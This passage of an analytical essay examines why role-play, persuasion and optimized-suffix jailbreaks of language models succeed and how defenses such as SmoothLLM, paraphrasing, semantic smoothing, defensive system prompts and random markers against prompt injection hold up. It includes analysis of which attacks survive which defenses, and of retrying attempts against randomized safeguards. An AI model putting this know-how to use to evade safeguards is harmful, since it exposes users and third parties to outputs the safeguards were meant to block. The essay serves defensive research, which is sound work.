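Across all five models, prompts that looked safer also shifted these components more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. He et al. take this as a sign that the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. But three of their models are versions of Llama, and the other two are versions of Vicuna, which is Llama with further training. The important components were in the same positions in Llama 2 and Vicuna, roughly as one would expect of two builds from the same source code, so the match is only weak evidence about Claude or GPT.

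### Do models converge on the same concepts?

If semantic jailbreaks exploit concepts that models share, we need to explain why separately trained models would share them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become larger and more capable, they converge on a common way of representing the world, even when their designs and training data differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and text as the shadows of one reality. The hypothesis is that models trained on enough of this data come to represent the reality behind it.

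Huh and colleagues compared models by how much their lists of nearest neighbors overlap, as Angell and colleagues later did. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. They offer several reasons, including that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that a larger model is more likely to find the best representation if one exists.

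For jailbreaks, the hypothesis would mean that a concept like "a teacher preparing a lesson" is close to much the same other concepts in every capable model. A prompt that uses the concept in one model should then have a similar effect in others.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of the evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Chance alone produces some similarity when a model has many dimensions and researchers test it on few items. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score tends to be by chance.

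Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that a picture no longer went with its own caption, and counting only similarity that exceeded almost everything the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then largely disappeared, but the overlap between lists of nearest neighbors remained. The models agreed on which items were near one another, but not on how near. By chance, the overlap between neighbor lists averages k/(n − 1) for k neighbors among n items, however many dimensions the models have, so ten neighbors among 1,024 items would overlap by about 1 percent. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the surviving scores differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

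Even the agreement about neighbors may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original comparison of text and images used only 1,024 pairs. With more data, the similarity collapsed unless the lists of neighbors grew in proportion. In a small collection, a photograph of a terrier may have other animals as its nearest neighbors, and two models can easily agree on that. In a large collection with hundreds of terriers, the models would have to agree on which terriers are most like it. However, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while conceding that nobody agrees on what the models are converging toward.

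Much of this dispute is about whether pictures and text lead to the same representation. Language models from different companies are an easier case, since they learn from much of the same text. But the evidence on both sides mostly concerns pictures, captions and general knowledge, and none of it directly tests concepts such as harm, permission or pretending.

The dispute affects how much weight to give two results on transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues reported near-perfect similarity between some independently developed models, but they measured it with CKA, one of the scores that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. This criticism applies less to their finding because they used the kind of measure that held up.

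A jailbreak that relies on a claimed profession may need models to agree only roughly, for example by associating nurses with legitimate questions about drugs. The point at which a model starts to refuse is a finer detail, set later in training, when each company uses its own examples and rules. Zhao and colleagues give some evidence that a model's concept of harm is separable from its willingness to refuse. After they trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the position of those requests on the harmfulness direction hardly moved. Two companies' models could therefore share a concept of harm and still start refusing at different points.

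### Applying the definition

Whether a prompt meets Pucella and Schneider's definition of an interface attack depends on what counts as a variant. If the variants are rotated copies of one model, every text jailbreak meets it, even a string of random characters. Hardly any jailbreak does if the variants are models from different companies. Wei and colleagues found that the AIM jailbreak succeeded on 75 percent of 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. On a further 317 requests, it succeeded on 86 percent with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude v1.3. Neither choice of variants separates semantic jailbreaks from other jailbreaks.

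A fairer test would be to train one language model several times from different random starts, with the same data and refusal training, and then try the same role-play and persuasion prompts on every copy. Gupta and colleagues retrained only small image classifiers this way. The closest evidence for language models comes from versions of one model that were trained further, all from the same starting point.

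The idea behind the definition fits semantic jailbreaks better than its wording does. The attacker who sent the shop a false price used an operation the server was supposed to perform. Someone who asks for a story with a villain, poses a hypothetical, or explains why they need some information is also using the system as intended. Novelists and students do these things every day, and a model that ignored good reasons would be less useful to doctors. In their account of competing objectives, Wei and colleagues make the same point about training. Developers penalize a model for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction to play a character is harmless in itself.

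Closing off such a feature hurts honest users, as it would in a program. Wei and colleagues thought Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. All the role-play attacks they tried on it failed, but Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same scripts.

A critic could answer that jailbreaks are easier to tell apart from ordinary use than the false price is. Nothing in any of the thousand copies of the shop's server marks the $1 order as wrong. A language model often does contain such a mark, since the detector that Zhao and colleagues built could recognize many jailbreaks that the model had complied with. That would make the model more like a server that looks up the correct price and then charges the customer's price anyway, which a programmer could fix as a bug without inventing a new rule.

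This is a good answer for jailbreaks that leave the model's internal signal of harm in place, as all the scripted templates did on the two Llama models. It doesn't help with persuasion prompts that the model represents as harmless. Recognizing those attacks, like recognizing the $1 order, takes information from elsewhere, and the comparison with a logic flaw is most convincing for them.

### Where the analogy strains

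GPT-4 and Claude have overlapping training data and similar training methods, but they don't share source code, which is what puts the same logic flaw in every copy of a program. Unrelated programs can still have the same logic flaw, though, because their programmers make the same assumptions. For example, two online shops built by strangers may both trust the price that a browser sends. The analogy between jailbreaks and logic flaws therefore holds only as a comparison between kinds of mistake. It doesn't imply that an attack will work everywhere, because another shop's programmer may have made the program look up the price itself.

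Another objection is that no document settles exactly when a model should answer a novelist's question about poisons. The shop's owner never wrote down that customers must pay the listed price either, so the two cases are alike so far.

Logic flaws and these jailbreaks differ in how well a written rule fixes them. "Charge the price in our records" takes a few lines of code and decides every order correctly, but "Help people who have a legitimate purpose" leaves the model to infer the purpose from text that the attacker wrote. Chen and colleagues list the ambiguity of natural language among the causes of jailbreaks, since a model can misread what a user intends. Better reading would help only up to a point, because a chemistry teacher and an impostor can send exactly the same message, and no model could tell them apart from the text alone. A rule that forbids the information to everyone avoids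 the problem, but it also turns the teacher away.

The most damaging objection to the analogy seems to be that jailbreaks transfer only partially, since GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 responded very differently to AIM. A defender could reply that both models had the relevant concept, and that Claude easily recognized role-play but apparently refused because its developer had trained it to. This is probably true, but if the same concept is harmless in one model and exploitable in another, the weakness is in how each developer's safeguards handle the concept, and developers don't share those safeguards. A shared concept gives attackers a place to start with every model but doesn't guarantee that they will get any further.

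The last difference is that programmers can check the repair of a logic flaw. Once the server looks up its own prices, no false price will work again, and another programmer can read the change and confirm it. Retraining a model changes which requests it refuses, but nobody can read the model to confirm that the flaw is gone. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 28 methods worked on a request, and by that measure all 32 requests succeeded on Claude v1.3, despite its resistance to role-play. They argue that larger models won't solve the problem of competing objectives, because the conflict is part of what developers train for. For instance, some safety training penalizes a model for moving too far from its original way of continuing text. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* suggests that techniques a model has learned to resist may still succeed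 in combination, if the combination is unlike anything in its safety training.

A software patch can succeed without fixing every logic flaw. Looking up the price doesn't stop an order for a negative number of cameras, and any large program has other logic flaws. By the same standard, Claude's resistance to role-play looks like a successful patch for one class of attack. But the evidence covers only the scripts that people had tried, whereas the price lookup also covers orders that nobody has thought of yet. Newly evolved personas later reduced refusals on several models released after the AIM jailbreak was well known.

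### The clerk

Role-play, hypothetical and persuasion jailbreaks may be more like deceiving a person than exploiting a program. For example, a caller might get a restricted drug from a pharmacy clerk by pretending to be a doctor with an urgent case. Security professionals call this social engineering, and it requires no software flaw.

The clerk comparison fits several facts that the logic flaw comparison fits badly. Clerks grow up in the same culture and respond to the same kinds of story, so a good story will fool many of them, though not all. Their employer can train them to be more suspicious but can't patch them, and a clerk with too much of this training will turn away real doctors. The comparison also allows for the two routes that Zhao and colleagues found. A persuasion prompt that looks harmless inside the model resembles a clerk who believes the caller, while a template that suppresses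 refusal but leaves the signal of harm in place resembles a clerk who doubts the request but complies anyway.

The comparison with a pharmacy clerk doesn't fit some other facts. No clerk would hand over the drug because the caller added a string of random characters, yet Ball and colleagues found that such strings push some models in much the same direction as a role-play script does. A clerk can also remember last week's caller, ask a colleague or ring the doctor's office. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh may be unable to do any of this unless the company builds it in. Pharmacies also employ different people, whereas everyone who uses a particular chatbot is talking to the same model.

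Someone who favors the logic-flaw explanation can also point to the pharmacy's procedure. If the rule is to release drugs to anyone who claims to be a doctor, the rule is wrong, and the clerk who followed it did nothing unusual. The pharmacy can require clerks to call back on a number from the medical register. Like the shop's repair, this replaces the customer's word with something the business can look up. A company that runs a chatbot could similarly confirm a user's profession outside the conversation and ignore what the user says about it. This works for persuasion that depends on a checkable claim, but an appeal to a good cause or an ongoing emergency may leave nothing to look up.

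A role-play or hypothetical framing can't be checked for truth, because it isn't presented as true. But working instructions for a weapon are as useful to an attacker inside a novel as outside one, so a safeguard can evaluate the answer and ignore the fiction around it. Wei and colleagues argue that such a safeguard must be about as capable as the model it protects, a condition they call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a forbidden answer written in it.

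## What does varying a safeguard's wording or input processing achieve?

A company that serves all its customers from one set of weights can't cheaply build a different model for each one, but it can cheaply alter each message before the model processes it or reword the safeguard's instructions. This surface variation leaves the model and its rules unchanged.

Researchers proposed most of these defenses in 2023 and 2024 and tested them on models of that time, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, so the success rates below are historical. For example, Angell said that optimized suffixes no longer work well on most models. The gap between suffixes and natural-language jailbreaks is more likely to have lasted, because it follows from what each defense leaves unchanged.

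### Random typing errors and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that optimized jailbreak suffixes are fragile, so their defense, SmoothLLM, deliberately adds typing errors to prompts. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2 to below 1 percent.

The defense makes N copies of each incoming prompt and replaces a random q percent of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half the answers are marked as jailbreaks, the service returns one of those, and otherwise it returns one of the rest. It returns marked answers because the simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, which counts any answer without them as a jailbreak, including ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The changed characters differ from copy to copy, while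 the weights, the refusal training and the system prompt stay fixed.

Robey and colleagues calculate the protection by assuming that a suffix works until k of its characters have changed. In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Changing 5 percent of such a prompt alters eight characters, usually including four or five in the suffix. By their formula, if k is 2, a single altered copy defeats the attack about 99 percent of the time, and a vote among ten copies almost never fails. If k is 5, one copy defeats the attack 51 percent of the time, and the vote does so 66 percent of the time. If k is 8, the attack fails only when all eight changes land in the suffix, so the vote is practically useless.

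Voting amplifies the average effect of the typing errors. By calculation, an attack that survives in 30 percent of copies gets past a vote of ten about 5 percent of the time, while one that survives in 70 percent gets past it 85 percent of the time. This works against the defender when the jailbreak is in plain language. Language models, like people, can follow a story in which one letter in twenty is wrong, so most copies of a role-play script still read as a role-play script.

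Robey and colleagues tested both kinds of jailbreak on four models, using ten copies of each prompt with 5 percent errors. The average success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 23.75 to 0.75 percent. For PAIR, which relies on fluent rewriting, it fell from 53 to 21.25 percent. PAIR's success rate roughly halved on Vicuna and GPT-4 but dropped from 76 to 12 percent on GPT-3.5, so fluent jailbreaks don't always survive the errors. This may be because PAIR keeps whatever phrasing happened to work, and some of its successes depend on that exact phrasing.

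SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover persuasive prompts. *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, a 2025 re-examination of the defense, still states the guarantee for a request followed by an adversarial suffix. In a persuasive message, the request and the attack are the same sentences, so there is no separate suffix to damage.

SmoothLLM also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With twenty copies and 5 percent errors, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. With 20 percent errors, the model sometimes replied that the message made no sense, and that reply counted as a jailbreak because it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. Running N copies also takes N times as much computation as an undefended model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, describe added computation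 as a general problem with defenses that avoid retraining, since many of them run the model several times or call another model for each request.

A defense without any randomness did just as well against the suffixes. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, and in the test by Robey and colleagues it cut the average success rate of suffixes to 0.5 percent, but that of PAIR only to 35.75 percent. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) also notes that such filters easily isolate suffix attacks but are less effective against others. As in Pucella and Schneider's comparison of diversity with type checking, a fixed check caught nearly everything that the random changes caught. However, the filter also blocks some harmless requests. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language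 Models*, found that two versions of it blocked an average of 6 and 9 percent of ordinary instructions.

### Paraphrasing and retokenizing

Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model answered it. The paraphrase's wording varies from run to run but is supposed to keep the prompt's meaning. They tested this only against optimized suffixes.

| Model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain request, no suffix |
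|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing lowered the success rate of the suffix attack to nearly that of a plain request. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with 95 percent of plain requests, because paraphrasing can remove what an attacker has added to a message but can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse.

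Alpaca's rate still fell a little, because ChatGPT sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful request. A rewriting model can therefore act as a second safeguard, but it is also a second target, as *Smoothed Embeddings* points out. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and searched for an input that would make it reproduce a ten-fragment string of adversarial text, and they found one that made it return the string exactly. Their search needs the paraphraser's weights, so it would be much harder against a company that keeps them private.

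Paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10 percent, and by 15 percent on Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and the target model then thanked the user for the information.

Retokenization comes closer to ASLR because it doesn't change the text. A model processes text in fragments called tokens, which a program builds by merging shorter pieces. If the program skips a random share of the merges, the model may receive "studying" as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues expected this to break attacks that rely on particular combinations of tokens. Skipping 40 percent of the merges cut the success rate of suffixes from 79 to 52 percent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 percent on Guanaco. It didn't help on Falcon.

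Retokenizing also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on Vicuna from 6 to 11 percent. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse text split in the usual way and were worse at refusing text split differently. Answers to ordinary requests also got worse. The share that a judge preferred to an older model's answers fell by about seven percentage points on Vicuna and four on Guanaco.

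Unlike a program, a language model has nothing outside Forrest's "box" that a developer could randomize without harm. Its behavior depends on how the text is split, spelled and phrased, so changing any of these also changes what it does for honest users.

### Smoothing over meaning

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) combines rewriting with voting. The method asks the model to rewrite each copy of the message instead of adding typing errors to it. Each copy is rewritten in one of seven ways: correcting its spelling, putting its verbs in the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating it, summarizing it, paraphrasing it or reformatting it. The model answers each rewritten copy, and a vote decides as in SmoothLLM. The rewriting varies, but the model stays the same and the meaning changes little.

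They also retested the earlier defenses against natural-language jailbreaks. The table gives their results for a Vicuna model with 13 billion weights, on 50 forbidden requests. The columns for suffixes and old PAIR prompts reuse attacks made against the undefended model, while the new PAIR prompts were developed against the defended model. The last column shows the share of detailed instructions, such as "use no capital letters", that the model followed in harmless requests.

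| Defense | Suffixes | Old PAIR prompts | New PAIR prompts | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 0% | 46% | 48% | 18.7% |
| Paraphrase by a second model | 20% | 36% | 70% | 29.8% |
| Smoothing by spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 68% | 42.9% |
| Smoothing by summary | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
| Random choice among the seven | 8% | 44% | 58% | 30.7% |
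| Learned choice among the seven | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |

All six defenses stopped at least 80 percent of the suffixes, but none did as well against an attacker who could write new prompts. Paraphrasing looks fairly effective against old PAIR prompts, but when the attacker could work against the defended model, paraphrasing lowered the success rate only from 76 to 70 percent. Adaptive attackers, who design their attacks around a defense, have defeated many published defenses. An attacker who writes in ordinary language may hardly need to adapt to a paraphraser, since a good paraphrase preserves the argument.

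Spelling correction damages a nonsense suffix, but a PAIR prompt contains few spelling errors to correct. Summaries did much better because they can drop the fictional setting and leave only the request, which the model may then refuse. Dropping the fiction changes the meaning of the message as well as its wording, which partly explains why summaries also harm legitimate requests. A summary can remove a novelist's story as easily as an attacker's, along with the instruction about capital letters.

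Choosing randomly among the seven methods worked less well than always summarizing. A small network trained to pick the method according to the message did best. It favored summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks and light corrections for harmless requests, so it did little harm to ordinary use. Ji and colleagues trained it partly on PAIR prompts, which may overstate its performance against PAIR, but it also did best of all the defenses against new prompts from AutoDAN, an attack missing from its training. Even so, 42 percent of those prompts succeeded. The improvement came from matching the method to the message's content, and randomness alone contributed little.

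Ji and colleagues also used the rewriting to study what optimized suffixes mean. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts with unreadable suffixes, and 83 of the paraphrases contained a recognizable tactic. Twenty-five asked for an unusual output format, 23 presented the request as a programming task, and 10 set up a role-play. To check whether Vicuna was inventing sensible instructions from noise, the researchers showed people two paraphrases of the same harmful request, made from different suffixes, along with Vicuna's answer to one of the original prompts. People picked the matching paraphrase 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

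If this holds for other models, some suffixes are partly semantic jailbreaks, written in a form that the model can interpret but people can't. That would help explain why a fifth of the suffixes survived paraphrasing in Ji and colleagues' tests, and it fits the earlier finding that a jailbreak's appearance doesn't predict whether it transfers.

### Rewording the system prompt

Developers can also vary the safeguard's instructions without changing the user's message. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness. The prompt gives two examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal, and tells the model to work out before answering whether the answer would break the ranking.

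The test paired 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, for 1,000 combinations. The defense lowered the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 66.4 to 3.6 percent, while an older defense that reminds the model to be responsible lowered it to 28.1 percent. The newer defense made ChatGPT's answers slightly worse on one set of ordinary questions. The decline was larger on another set, where the share of answers that a judge preferred to a baseline fell from 96 to 88 percent.

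Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the prompt's exact wording mattered. They tested seven versions: the original, two with a different harmless example, two with a different harmful example, and two with the instruction rephrased by ChatGPT. The attack success rate averaged 4.5 percent on ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 1.8, and 22.5 percent on Vicuna 13B, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Without the defense, Vicuna's rate was 64.5 percent. On ChatGPT, removing parts of the prompt had a bigger effect than rewording it. The success rate was 10.8 percent without the two examples and 10.5 percent without the reasoning step.

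Adding the rule made a large difference, but rewording it made little. The researchers present this as good news for developers who worry that a safeguard might depend on a lucky phrase. It is discouraging for diversity as a defense, because a faithful paraphrase gives the model the same instruction and will probably fail against much the same kinds of attack.

With the original wording of the defense prompt, gradient-optimized prompts succeeded on Vicuna 13B only 5 percent of the time and altered spellings or encodings 2.5 percent, but role-play with a single character still succeeded 37 percent of the time and role-play with several characters 48 percent. Zhang and colleagues don't report these figures for the rewordings, or whether all seven versions failed on the same prompts, so the averages don't prove that all seven had the same weaknesses.

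If a company picks a version of its system prompt at random for each conversation, a fixed jailbreak succeeds at its average rate across the versions. Picking among ChatGPT's seven would give a success rate of 4.5 percent, no better than using the original every time. Writing more versions doesn't help either. A jailbreak that works against 50,000 of a million rewordings succeeds 5 percent of the time, the same as one that works against five of a hundred, even though a million rewordings provide about 20 bits of entropy. An extra bit of entropy in ASLR halves the attacker's chance, but extra rewordings don't, because a jailbreak that relies on role-play doesn't need to match the wording.

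Rotating a safeguard's wording might still help against an attacker who has extracted the system prompt and written a reply to its exact sentences, much as re-randomizing helps after an address leak. But when Zhang and colleagues tried four attack prompts that told ChatGPT to change its priorities, which raised the average success rate from 3.6 to 7.8 percent, the prompts argued against the rule itself, and every rewording would contain that rule.

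Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, also criticize fixed defense prompts because they can't adapt to different requests. Their method varies the safeguard with the request, using a small network that takes the model's internal representation of the message and generates a signal to steer the model toward answering or refusing. They report that this does better than fixed prompts, especially on models with weak safety training and on harmless requests that look dangerous. Like the trained selector that Ji and colleagues used, the network varies the defense deliberately, so its advantage isn't evidence that random rewording helps.

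### Random markers around untrusted text

Many AI services use a model to process text from strangers, such as web pages or emails. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, hoping the model will follow them. A service can place markers around the untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. If the markers are always the same, an attacker who knows them can write a false end marker and put instructions after it, where they appear to come from the service.

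A random marker for each request prevents this forgery. If the marker is as long as AutoRand's SQL key, an attacker who writes his page in advance has almost no chance of guessing it. As with instruction-set randomization, the defense depends on a secret the attacker doesn't know. An assistant that repeats its instructions could reveal the marker, just as phpBB's error page revealed its SQL key.

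Software stops injected code or SQL from working without the key, but nothing enforces the marker in a prompt. The model processes the marker, the untrusted text and the instruction to treat that text as data in the same way, as text that affects which words come next. Web page text between the markers can therefore influence the model without forging them, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a payment. If such text works 10 percent of the time, a longer marker won't lower that rate.

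The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and values to the database separately, so that values are never run as commands. A language model has no such built-in boundary between instructions and data. The agency warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advised designers to limit the damage a model can do when an injection succeeds.

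Markers are even less useful against jailbreaks typed by the user. A chatbot is supposed to follow its user's instructions, so the service can't tell the model to treat the whole message as data. The role-play script appears where the user's instructions belong, and the model often role-plays on request.

### Fifty attempts

The success rates above mostly describe single attempts, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5 percent per attempt, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding by the 14th attempt and about a 92 percent chance by the 50th. To hold the risk over 50 attempts to 5 percent, the defender would need to reduce the success rate to about 0.1 percent per attempt. By comparison, an attacker who makes 50 guesses at a 16-bit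 address has a total chance of success below 0.1 percent.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. A success rate of 5 percent could mean that every request has a 5 percent chance on each attempt, or that 5 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a refused request never works. Many prompts fall in between, such as those that both failed and succeeded on the same model in the study by Angell and colleagues.

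Randomizing a safeguard gives attackers more reason to repeat an attack. SmoothLLM changes different characters each time, so resending an identical prompt gives the attacker another chance. The suffix that failed once five characters had changed got past the vote 34 percent of the time, which gives it a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Attackers can also vary the prompt themselves. Xu and colleagues describe a family of jailbreaks that reorder words, insert separators or add spaces until a version gets through. This variation helps the attacker, who needs only one version to succeed.

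The defender's best response is to penalize failed attempts, as PaX's developers suggested with their crash monitor. If a company closes an account after ten refusals, an attacker with a 5 percent chance per attempt has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding before the account is closed. How much that helps depends on how easily he can open another account, and on how many legitimate users, such as nurses and novelists, also reach ten refusals.

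## Do independently built programs or models fail in different places?

Rewording a safeguard leaves its rule in place, so jailbreaks that work through meaning usually survive. A defender could go further and run systems that differ in what they do. Evans and colleagues distinguish this higher-level diversity from automatic methods such as ASLR. Developers have to understand what the program must do to change its behavior without breaking anything its users rely on. That usually takes manual work, and a defense that keeps changing would need many variants. Evans and colleagues add that people build these variants case by case, which makes the protection they give much harder to reason about.

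An attacker guessing a 28-bit address has a known chance of success, but nobody can calculate the chance that a second team writing the online shop's server would repeat the first team's mistake. Finding out requires giving separate teams the same problem and counting how often their programs fail on the same inputs.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one description, every program processes each input, and a vote decides the output. N-variant systems, by contrast, derive their copies from a single program. The idea of N-version programming comes from hardware, where parts wear out at different times, so a spare usually still works when the first part breaks. Software doesn't wear out, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt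 of NASA, warns that the hardware result doesn't automatically carry over to design faults. Engineers used the method on the Airbus A310, where two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, using 15 conditions such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million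 random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs (calculated from the test statistic in the paper). At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255, and eight failed together on two of them.

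About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults they had analyzed all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct on paper but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

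Programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found later that many coinciding failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. Comparing two systems' mistakes therefore doesn't show how often they will fail together, so a defender has to test them on the same inputs.

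### The dispute over the experiment

The sharpest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the two people who had proposed N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a casual development process, too little testing and too small a problem. In a later UCLA experiment with six programs, each written in a different language, identical faults were rare.

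In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said they had followed Avizienis's own published definition of the method. The UCLA team had counted matching faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the six programs had little room to differ. Knight and Leveson pointed out that Eckhardt's group, working with 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's, had run the same kind of test as theirs and reached the same conclusion.

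The objection about size is partly fair, since the programs averaged only 554 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. But their critics claimed that a stricter process would make failures independent, and had no test to support this.

The best argument for N-version programming comes from Knight and Leveson's own figures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input per million (calculated from the individual failure rates), making failures more than 600 times rarer.

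### The same problem, given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

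In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different companies' agents and both failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already contains the third point.

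Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173 (calculated). Voting also can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

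### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the study considered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

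The random baseline exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models might pick the same one. This matters little to a defender, who is exposed whether the shared mistake comes from similarities between the models or from the question itself.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

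*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure called CAPA that also corrects for accuracy. CAPA is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree about 81.3 percent of the time, mostly by both being right. If these two agree 90 percent of the time, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

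Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes overlapped more. Using a different network design didn't seem to be enough to prevent this.

These two studies are not fully independent, because Goel and colleagues took their data from the same public leaderboard as Kim and colleagues' larger dataset. Both also mainly measured knowledge and reasoning rather than resistance to jailbreaks. Companies train their models to refuse in different ways, so models that give the same wrong answers on a chemistry test may not be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

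The studies bear more directly on safeguards that use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after allowing for accuracy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same concern about software that AI systems write, protect and test. If all three systems learned from the same kind of data, the one writing the software may introduce a flaw that the one protecting it misses and the one testing it never checks for.

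### Two checks that each miss one jailbreak in ten

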